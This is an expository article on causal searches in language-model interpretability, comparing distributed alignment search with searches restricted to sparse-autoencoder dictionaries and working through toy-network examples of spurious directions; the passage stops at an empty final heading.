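# Restricting causal searches in language models to learned feature dictionaries

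## Causal searches, feature dictionaries and the proposal to combine them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. One of its tasks is to find where a language model stores a concept, such as the country a city is in. Researchers test a candidate location by intervention: they copy its contents from a run of the model on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as it should if the concept were stored there. Automated searches can test far more candidates than a person could, but this freedom means they can return a location that changes the output as expected even though the model does not use it for the concept. One proposed remedy is to restrict the search to the features of a dictionary, a fixed set of directions that a separate network (usually a sparse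 autoencoder) has already learned from unlabelled text.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the main vector at each token has 4,096 numbers.

The residual stream is the vector at each token's position that runs through the model from the first layer to the last. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched only the residual stream in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, because everything the other parts of the model contribute has to pass through it.

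Those other parts are attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

The individual coordinates of these vectors are called neurons, though some papers use the word more narrowly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) mostly uses it for coordinates in places like the inside of an MLP layer, where the non-linear function acts on each coordinate and so gives the coordinates a special status. The residual stream has no such axes, because rotating it and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would give the same model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025), a later benchmark, defines a neuron as any single coordinate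 of any activation vector, and work on causal search generally uses this broader definition.

Few neurons stand for just one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them is superposition.

The idea assumes that a model represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore store many more features than it has neurons if it tolerates some interference, in which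 an active feature makes others appear weakly present. If features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, this interference is rare and does little harm. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks. They trained one to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how far this carries over to large models, but the result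 explains why a search for concepts should look at directions and not only at neurons.

### Interchange interventions and the RAVEL task

A causal search begins with a hypothesis about the algorithm behind the model's answers. For RAVEL's questions about cities, Mueller and colleagues use an algorithm in which three variables hold the country, continent and language of the city named in the text. Another variable holds which of these the question is about, and the algorithm outputs the matching value. A causal variable is a concept in such an algorithm that researchers try to find inside the model.

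The test for a causal variable is the interchange intervention. It takes two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be "Paris is a city in the country of" and the source "Tokyo is a city in the country of". The researcher runs the model on the source and records the value of some set of features *F*. The model then runs on the base, except that *F* takes the recorded value. If *F* holds the country, the answer should change from France to Japan. In symbols, with $\mathcal{M}$ for the model, $x$ for the base and $x'$ for the source, the intervention yields

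$$\hat{y} = \mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow \text{get}(\mathcal{M},\,x',\,F)}(x).$$

Many papers call the same operation activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms. Copying a value from a real run, instead of setting *F* to an arbitrary number, ensures that the feature takes a value it reaches on some input.

A second check tests whether *F* holds only the country. The researcher keeps the same Tokyo features and changes the base prompt to "Paris is in the continent of", and the answer should remain Europe. If the features hold the continent instead, the swap should change the continent to Asia and leave the country as France. A successful country swap makes the model represent Paris as being in both Japan and Europe. This contradiction is intended, because if the hypothesised algorithm keeps country and continent in separate variables, a researcher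 can change one without the other. Huang and colleagues warn that a perfect separation may not exist in a real model. Every supervised method they tried had difficulty separating country from language.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the model gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Researchers normally count the most likely next token as the model's output, and they first discard prompts that the model gets wrong without any intervention. The score describes a distribution of input pairs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses that a high score means the hypothesis reproduces the model's behaviour under the kind of intervention tested, but does not by itself justify claims about what would have happened in an individual case.

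RAVEL turns the two checks into one number. Its city data cover 3,552 cities, six attributes and 150 prompt templates, and the benchmark holds back some cities or some templates for testing. *Cause* is the accuracy on prompts about the targeted attribute, where the answer should change. *Iso* is the accuracy on prompts about attributes that should stay put. The disentangle score is their average:

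$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

A score of 70% is much less impressive than it sounds, because a method that swaps nothing scores 50% by failing every Cause test and passing every Iso test. A method that swaps the entire activation vector does the reverse, so it should also score somewhere near 50%. Huang and colleagues measured about 40% for it.

### Distributed alignment search

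The simplest search, which swaps groups of neurons, can miss a variable that the network clearly represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network of two neurons. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. It adds the neurons, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive.

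On the input (0, 1) the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the value of the first input from source to base should change the answer to "true". But copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false", because the network represents the first input along a direction at an angle to the neurons. Undoing the rotation gives two coordinates that equal the two inputs, and copying the first coordinate gives 0.08, which is "true".

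Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the right angle from data. It goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on a base and a source input, and take the activation vector at one chosen layer and token from each run.
2. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix *R*, which rotates them without stretching. Each new coordinate is a mixture of neurons.
3. Replace the first *k* rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
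4. Rotate the result back and let the model finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with the answer that the algorithm predicts. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the predicted answer a low probability.
6. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeat over many pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

If *P* is the matrix whose columns are the *k* learned directions, the whole swap comes down to

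$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source vectors. The part of the difference that lies in the learned subspace moves across, and the rest of the base vector stays. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis; with no rotation it reduces to swapping neurons. In the original method the researcher has to set *k* by hand. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), called boundless DAS, learns the size of the subspace as well.

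DAS can do much better than a search over neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both pairs equal, or both unequal), and looked for one variable per pair. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached an IIA of at most 0.60, compared with about 0.50 for guessing, while DAS reached 1.00. Both methods' scores come from the data used for fitting, but fitting alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

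The problem with DAS is that it considers every direction in the space and uses the labels to choose among them. Geiger and colleagues also ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which solve the task no better than chance. It did not raise the IIA on small networks, but it did on networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, even though there was no learned algorithm to find. In trained models, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a subspace learned by DAS often changes the output more than copying the entire vector does. For one film review in a small Qwen model, a single direction had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. They trace most of the excess to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the effect grows beyond the network's own. A direction may also work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant,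 though researchers dispute that interpretation.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a theorem that gives a more general reason to limit what a search may consider. Under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm if any mapping between them is allowed. DAS allows only rotations, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But a weaker form of the problem remains, because the more powerful a supervised search is, the more easily it overfits by finding a mapping that works only on the pairs used for the search.

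### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approaches the same vectors without any hypothesis. It is a small network that takes in an activation vector, rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and tries to lose as little as possible on the way. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give the standard form. The encoder turns the activation *x* into a longer vector *f*:

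$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_x) + b_e).$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to minimise, over a large collection *X* of activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1\Big).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the SAE fails to reproduce. The second term adds up the entries of *f*, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. The loss uses no labels.

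Each entry of *f* is a latent. It has an encoder direction, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. Because the two directions can differ, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats reading and writing as distinct operations. The learned directions together form the dictionary, and its size is the number of latents. Huang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on Llama2-7B's 4,096-dimensional vectors, whereas an orthogonal rotation of the same vectors gives at most 4,096 directions at once. The dictionary is designed to be larger because the model may pack more features than dimensions into its activations, in which case a faithful list of features has to be longer than the vector.

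An SAE is also described by its L0, the number of latents active on a token, usually given as an average. The SAEs in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) have a dictionary size of 4,096 and an L0 of 64, so about 1.6% of the latents are active at a time. A low L0 tends to make the latents easier to interpret but the reconstruction worse. Some designs fix L0 directly, such as the top-k SAE, which keeps only the *k* most active latents and sets the rest to zero. This avoids a side effect of the penalty in the loss above, which shrinks the latents that should be active along with those that should not.

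### Restricting the search to the dictionary

Training an SAE does not show which of its latents, if any, encode a given concept, such as a city's country. DAS needs no separate step to match directions to concepts because it learns its directions for a chosen concept. Under the proposal, researchers first train an SAE on unlabelled activations and freeze its dictionary. They then use labelled base and source pairs only to choose which latents to swap. This supervised step cannot retrain the encoder or decoder, change a latent's direction or combine several latents into a new one.

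For a chosen set *S* of latents, the interchange intervention encodes both inputs, gives the latents in *S* their source values and decodes. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_b + \sum_{i \in S}\big(f_i(x_s) - f_i(x_b)\big)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent *i* and $\hat{x}_b$ is the reconstruction of the base activation. DAS can push the activation along any direction it likes. Here the push has to be a sum of dictionary directions, each in the amount by which its latent differs between the two inputs.

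Mueller and colleagues tested this arrangement with public dictionaries for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Chaudhary and Geiger tested it with four public dictionaries for the older GPT-2 small. Both teams chose latents with a learned mask, a set of on/off switches trained on interchange interventions. Huang and colleagues had earlier used a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the latents, and kept the latents that it gave enough weight.

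A dictionary trained without labels can still be tailored to the task. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per type of entity, each of which mentioned an entity from the training set. A ready-made, general-purpose dictionary is not tailored in this way. Even when the search is restricted to a dictionary, other choices still depend on supervision, above all the layer and the token at which to intervene.

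Supporters hope that restricting the search to a dictionary will produce fewer false positives. An SAE is unlikely to devote a latent to a direction that happens to change the output on the training pairs but has no other role in the model. The search also cannot adjust a frozen dictionary to fit the labels, so a set of latents that passes the test has some support from outside the test. Researchers can use one dictionary for any number of concepts, whereas DAS has to learn a new subspace for each. They can also interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it, which can reveal that a supposed "country" latent actually represents capital cities.

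Doubters reply that the search inherits every error in the dictionary. A rotation loses no information, but an SAE is exactly invertible only when its reconstruction error is zero, and Huang and colleagues note that the analysis becomes less faithful to the model as that error grows. Training without labels also doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the right directions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAE fits in a setting with 256 known features. None recovered all the features, and at the best of five sparsity penalties, an average of 23 features had a close match.

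Even a latent that closely matches a known feature may have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) likewise compared latents with known features, then intervened on those that matched. Up to 77% of the matched features were causally inert in a poor SAE, and 9% still were in an excellent one, including some that matched almost perfectly in direction. These percentages come from controlled settings and need not hold for a large language model, but they count against choosing latents by resemblance or correlation alone. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about the common practice of ranking latents by how their activity varies with a behaviour, since a stronger association need not mean a larger effect under intervention. Choosing latents by interchange intervention, as the learned masks do, avoids that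 particular mistake.

A search restricted to a feature dictionary cannot find a direction that the dictionary lacks. Mueller and colleagues found SAE latents no better than plain neurons for locating causal variables, while DAS did best overall. DAS's lead may come partly from the overfitting that the restriction is meant to prevent and partly from real structure that the dictionaries missed. When a restricted search finds nothing, a researcher cannot tell from the IIA alone whether the model has no such variable or the dictionary has no latents for it.

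## How an unrestricted search finds directions the model does not use

The opposite error is a spurious finding, in which a causal search returns a direction or set of latents that passes the causal test even though the model does not use it to represent the concept.

An unrestricted search can find a direction the model does not use in at least three ways. A swap may push the model into an internal state that no input produces, and the answer may change only because of how the model behaves in that state. The direction may encode a different concept that varies with the intended one, as a city's language varies with its country. Or the search may have overfitted to the input pairs in its training set. Testing on new pairs can reveal overfitting, but it may not reveal the other two problems.

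### A spurious direction in a three-neuron network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network multiplies a number *x* by (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden neurons, then adds these up with the output weights (0, 2, 1):

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x.$$

The network copies its input to its output through the third neuron. The first neuron also holds *x*, but its output weight is zero, so changing the neuron's value has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. They call the second neuron dormant because it is zero on every input but would change the output if set to another value.

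Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping the third neuron turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Swapping the first neuron gives (5, 0, 1), which leaves the output at 1. Swapping the second changes nothing, because it is 0 for both inputs.

Now consider the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the first two neurons. A swap along *v* works like this:

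1. The source's projection on *v* is 5/√2 and the base's is 1/√2, so the difference is 4/√2.
2. Adding that much of *v* to the base adds 2 to the first neuron and 2 to the second.
3. The hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

For any base *x* and source *x′*, the same steps give

$$h_{\text{new}} = \left(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad y = (x'-x) + x = x'.$$

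The swap therefore succeeds on every pair of inputs, although the third neuron keeps its base value. The disconnected neuron differs between the two inputs, so swapping along the direction changes the dormant neuron, which changes the output. This works only when a single direction combines the two neurons. If a researcher instead swaps both neurons as a two-dimensional block, the hidden layer becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

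DAS scores directions only by their effect on the output, so it does not favor the third neuron over *v*. More data would not help, because both score perfectly on all possible data.

### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using a task called indirect object identification. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then describes John giving something away and stops just before the recipient's name. The model has to supply Mary, the name that appears only once.

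Wang and colleagues had traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream, mostly about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups but contributes little to the task.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in the hidden activations of that MLP layer, and another in the residual stream just after it. They swapped each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. A successful swap should make the model answer "John". The test prompts had names, objects, places and a sentence template that DAS had not seen in training.

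Their main measure was the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token, and the difference is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. It averages about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. A decrease of 100% removes the model's preference, and a larger decrease reverses it.

| Swapped part | Decrease in logit difference | Interchange intervention accuracy |
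|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping one direction inside the layer removes almost half of the logit difference. The rowspace and nullspace figures suggest why. The layer passes its 3,072 hidden activations through a matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, that outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on anything later in the model. These dimensions form the nullspace of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the directions at right angles to them form its rowspace.

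Swapping only the nullspace part of the DAS direction has no effect, as the algebra guarantees, but removing that part from the direction reduces the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. This matches the toy network, with the nullspace part as the disconnected neuron and the rowspace part as the (nearly) dormant one. Makelov and colleagues prove that such a direction has the greatest effect when it mixes the two parts equally, which would give each a length of about 0.71. The measured lengths were 0.65 and 0.75. The nullspace part also separated the two name orders much more clearly than the rowspace part.

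The residual-stream direction has no exact nullspace component to remove, because the later attention heads together read every dimension of the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues instead approximated the rowspace with the 192 dimensions read by three name movers. The direction had 91% of its length in those dimensions, compared with about half for a random direction, and removing the rest lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They also found that only the heads known to produce the position signal write to this direction in a way that depends on name order. DAS had therefore found a well-supported direction and a dubious one at different places in the same model, on the same task.

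To test whether the MLP layer processes the position signal in some hidden way, Makelov and colleagues gave a copy of the layer random weights and ran DAS on its activations. They added the change that each swap caused in the random copy's output to the real layer's output, so that the rest of the model worked normally. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than before. This is the best evidence in the paper, since a random layer cannot have learned to represent name order.

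Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. Suppose one part of a model sends a concept to a later part through the residual stream, past an MLP layer that plays no role. The layer's input contains the concept, and its hidden activations usually preserve enough of it to give a direction that varies with the concept. The layer's output matrix can write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one that the later part reads, so another hidden direction can affect the later part. DAS only has to combine these two hidden directions. Searching for larger subspaces does not help. With 100 dimensions in the MLP layer, the decrease was 62%, and it fell to 17% when the researchers separated each direction into its two parts and swapped all the parts together.

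### The dispute over the rowspace test

Researchers can test any direction in an MLP layer by swapping along its rowspace part alone and measuring how much of the original swap's effect remains. A large drop means that the original swap relied on differences between the inputs that the rest of the model cannot use.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that good explanations fail this test too. Their example is the third neuron of the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone had treated as correct. It splits into a nullspace part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a rowspace part (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along the rowspace part, with a base of 1 and a source of 5, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the correct direction would count as an illusion by this standard.

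The 20% figure depends on leaving the rowspace part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues swap along the line that the rowspace part spans, which is equivalent to stretching it back to length one. The output is then 5, and the third neuron passes. Stretching therefore reduces the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would increase it. Even with stretching, the test fails to exclude the spurious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the toy network, because the network has a single output and its rowspace is a single line. Without stretching, the spurious direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. In GPT-2 small the rowspace has 768 dimensions, so different directions can have quite different rowspace parts and the test can distinguish between them.

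Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that the directions along which a network's activations vary need not be at right angles to the nullspace of the next layer. In the toy network, all activations lie on the line through (1, 0, 1), which has a component in the nullspace. A direction that follows how the activations vary can easily have a large nullspace component, so they regard the supposed illusions as ordinary facts about distributed representations.

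Makelov and colleagues themselves concede that the labels in the toy network are arbitrary. In an appendix, they describe the same hidden layer with three new axes:

$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0), \quad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(-1,1,-2), \quad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(-1,1,1).$$

On an input *x*, the coordinates along these axes are *x*/√2, −3*x*/√6 and 0, and their output weights are √2, 0 and √3. In these coordinates, the "spurious" direction $d_1$ carries the input to the output, $d_2$ is disconnected and $d_3$ is dormant. The original third neuron is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. Swapping its value also puts the network in a state that no input produces, since (1, 0, 5) is not a multiple of (1, 0, 1). Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula *x* − *x* + *x*, where either positive term could count as the copy of the input.

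So nothing in the toy network determines which direction is spurious. Makelov and colleagues reply that the same rotation would be harder to justify in a real transformer, because it would have to mix the activations of an MLP layer with those of other components. They assume that components are meaningful units, and they cite evidence that attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work. They also find it implausible that the MLP layer contains two real position signals that cancel each other out, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components, and because the effect appears with random weights.

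The two teams also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find anything, since they routinely see far higher values, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in a larger model. They add that a percentage decrease in logit difference can be misleading. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the model's answer stays the same.

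That case is far from the one in GPT-2 small, where a 46.7% decrease from the average logit difference would lower the odds from 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several heads share the work on this task, so we shouldn't expect any single component to flip the answer. Wu and colleagues' results support this argument. DAS scored an IIA of 0% on every individual head in layer 8, including the two whose removal from the full set did the most damage. We therefore can't tell from a low IIA for one component whether it is idle or one of several contributors.

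When Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment, they got nearly the same accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, and concluded that the MLP layer holds hardly any information about name position. Both teams therefore agree on where the model keeps the signal. The reply weakens the rowspace test as a definition of a spurious finding, but it does not account for the direction found in the random layer. A swap can substantially change the output on unseen prompts even though the layer has learned nothing about the concept, so such a change is not enough to locate a concept. A sharp drop in the rowspace test is still a good reason to be suspicious of a direction found in an MLP layer, especially if swapping the whole layer also has no effect.

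Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where an earlier signal cannot bypass the swap at that token, and checking which components write to and read from the direction. Those checks require some knowledge of how the model performs the task, which researchers often lack.

### Directions that carry a correlated concept

In the toy network, the first neuron holds *x* just as accurately as the third. A linear probe, a classifier trained to predict a concept from activations, could not show that the network uses only one of them. An interchange intervention can, because swapping the first neuron alone does not change the output. But this test rules out a correlated direction only when the model does not use it. If the model uses a correlated concept to produce its answer, swapping that concept will change the answer too.

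Probes are the clearest example of how much a supervised method can learn from correlates alone. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, an image classifier. For a concept such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 horse-free images that the probe wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe to separate these from other horse-free images. The second probe's training data contained no horses, but the probe should still learn whatever caused the first one's errors, such as grass or hay.

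On new images, half of which contained the target object, the second kind of probe was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

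Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy of ordinary probes comes from spurious correlations. Their design probably exaggerates this, because they used the first probe to choose the second probe's examples. The second probe may therefore partly copy the first one's direction, including whatever is right about it. Their visualisations separately support the conclusion. The probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and both became much fainter when the researchers subtracted the second probe's direction from the first. A probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a sign of sky.

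These results concern an image model and classifiers rather than a language model and interchange interventions, so the percentages do not carry over to DAS, but the general problem does. If every training pair that changes the country also changes the language, a direction for either one can produce the right answers on those pairs. Testing on new cities will not reveal the mistake, because country and language vary together there too. RAVEL's *Iso* prompts can reveal it, but only for correlates that the researcher has thought of.

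### Overfitting and unlimited maps

Overfitting is the most familiar of the three problems, and its extent depends on the data and the search. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on prompts with only two names and one template, and the effect was much larger on those prompts than on a varied test set. They had expected DAS to find working directions in every layer by exploiting chance patterns in such a small dataset. It did find directions with small positive effects in some layers that have no role in the task, but none came close to the effect in layer 8. A single linear direction apparently has limited capacity to memorise the training data in this setting.

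Their second experiment, on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, is more vulnerable to this criticism. They looked for directions in MLP layers along which swapping in activations from a prompt about the Colosseum, for example, would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The swaps often worked, and the effect disappeared when they kept only the rowspace part. But they fitted and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to return the source prompt's answer and would probably fail on any other fact. The experiment shows that DAS can find a direction in a layer for a single pair, which is a much weaker result than the one for name order.

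The risk grows when the search can use curved maps as well as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem about unrestricted mappings mentioned earlier. Here an alignment map is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which the researcher then swaps. The theorem makes five assumptions:

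1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some activation vector exists that would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers are suitably ordered, to give each variable of the algorithm its own place.
5. The network solves the task.

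Under these conditions, some map always gives an IIA of 100% for every variable in the algorithm. Roughly, the second assumption means that a sufficiently complicated map can identify the inputs from the activations, and the third means that it can always reach a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself can therefore compute the algorithm. The result covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, and combinations of them, which are the kinds researchers use in practice.

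The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. The task was again indirect object identification, and the algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. In the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map reached an IIA close to 100% at every stage of training, including before training began, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. The map also worked on randomly initialised models of every size tested. These models could not do the task, so the results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can.

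Researchers also learn less about where a network represents a variable when they use more powerful maps. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of objects, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to isolate in the earlier layer. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer.

The near-perfect scores came from held-out sentences that could contain names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed to generalise. A held-out test is therefore stricter when the test set differs more from the training set. Held-out testing also does not solve the problem in GPT-2 small's MLP layer, where the direction was linear and worked on new names in a new template.

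Geiger and colleagues, who helped develop causal abstraction, accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. In their view, a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some map gives control over it. But they hold that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on untested inputs, and that a map is unlikely to help with this if its variables have little to do with how the network works.

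The search therefore needs some limit, but the theorem does not determine which one. A researcher can allow only neurons, only linear subspaces or only the latents of a dictionary, and each choice rests on an assumption about how models store concepts. Sutter and colleagues found that the scores of linear maps followed Pythia's progress on the task much more closely than those of non-linear maps. They took this as an intuitive reason to favour linearity but could not turn it into a formal argument. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. They conclude that researchers have to choose the restriction case by case.

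## What the restriction excludes and what it lets through

The case for restricting a search to a dictionary assumes that the directions a model uses also describe its activations well, while most spurious directions do not. The three-neuron network is simple enough for us to calculate how this works and what can go wrong.

### A dictionary for the toy network

Makelov and colleagues did not train a dictionary on their network, so the following calculation is only an illustration that uses their numbers. On an input *x*, the hidden neurons are (*x*, 0, *x*), so every activation lies on the line through (1, 0, 1). For positive inputs, an ideal dictionary needs just one direction, *d* = (1, 0, 1)/√2, and its latent takes the value √2·*x*. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the swap works like this:

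1. The latent is √2 on the base and 5√2 on the source, so the difference is 4√2.
2. Adding that much of *d* to the base adds (4, 0, 4).
3. The hidden layer becomes (5, 0, 5), and the output is 2·0 + 1·5 = 5.

Any other pair gives a hidden layer of (*x′*, 0, *x′*) and an output of *x′*. The swap therefore succeeds and leaves the network in a state that the source input produces. Swapping along the spurious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gave the same output, but through the hidden state (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. A search restricted to this dictionary cannot return that direction, because the dictionary does not contain it.

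The dispute over axes doesn't affect this result either, because rotating the hidden layer rotates the activations and the dictionary together. But *d* includes the first neuron, which has no effect on the output. In the version of the rowspace test that Wu and colleagues used, *d* would keep only 10% of its effect, while the spurious direction would keep 40%. Training produces *d* because the activations lie along it, regardless of how the later layers use them.

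Accurate reconstruction is not enough to exclude the spurious swap. Suppose the dictionary instead has two directions, (1, ½, 0) and (0, −½, 1), and both latents take the value *x*. Together they give (*x*, 0, *x*), so the reconstruction is perfect. Yet swapping only the latent for (1, ½, 0) gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = \left(x',\ \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad y = (x'-x) + x = x'.$$

This passes the test on every pair while the third neuron keeps its base value, as in the original example. Only the sparsity penalty counts against this dictionary. With directions scaled to length one, its two latents have a total activity of about 2.24*x*, compared with 1.41*x* for the single latent. Training a real SAE also minimizes reconstruction error, so the penalty may not always rule out such a dictionary.

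Real dictionaries have thousands of latents, but few affect any one swap, because a latent that is inactive on both inputs contributes nothing. If 64 latents are active on each input, at most 128 can contribute, even if the search has selected thousands. DAS has no such limit, since two activation vectors almost always differ at least slightly along any direction.

The restriction limits the damage but does not keep the model in its usual states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping coordinates between natural activations can produce an unnatural one. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*, copying the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point and the vertical coordinate of the top point gives (*r*, *r*), which is √2·*r* from the centre and so outside the disc. The proof extends to every shape except a box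 aligned with the axes. Swapping only some latents is also a coordinate swap, with latents as the coordinates, so it can create combinations that never occur naturally. In the paper's experiments, SAE reconstructions already differed measurably from natural activations. Such a difference is harmless if it does not affect the later layers' computation, but it can mislead if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use.

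### How many choices remain

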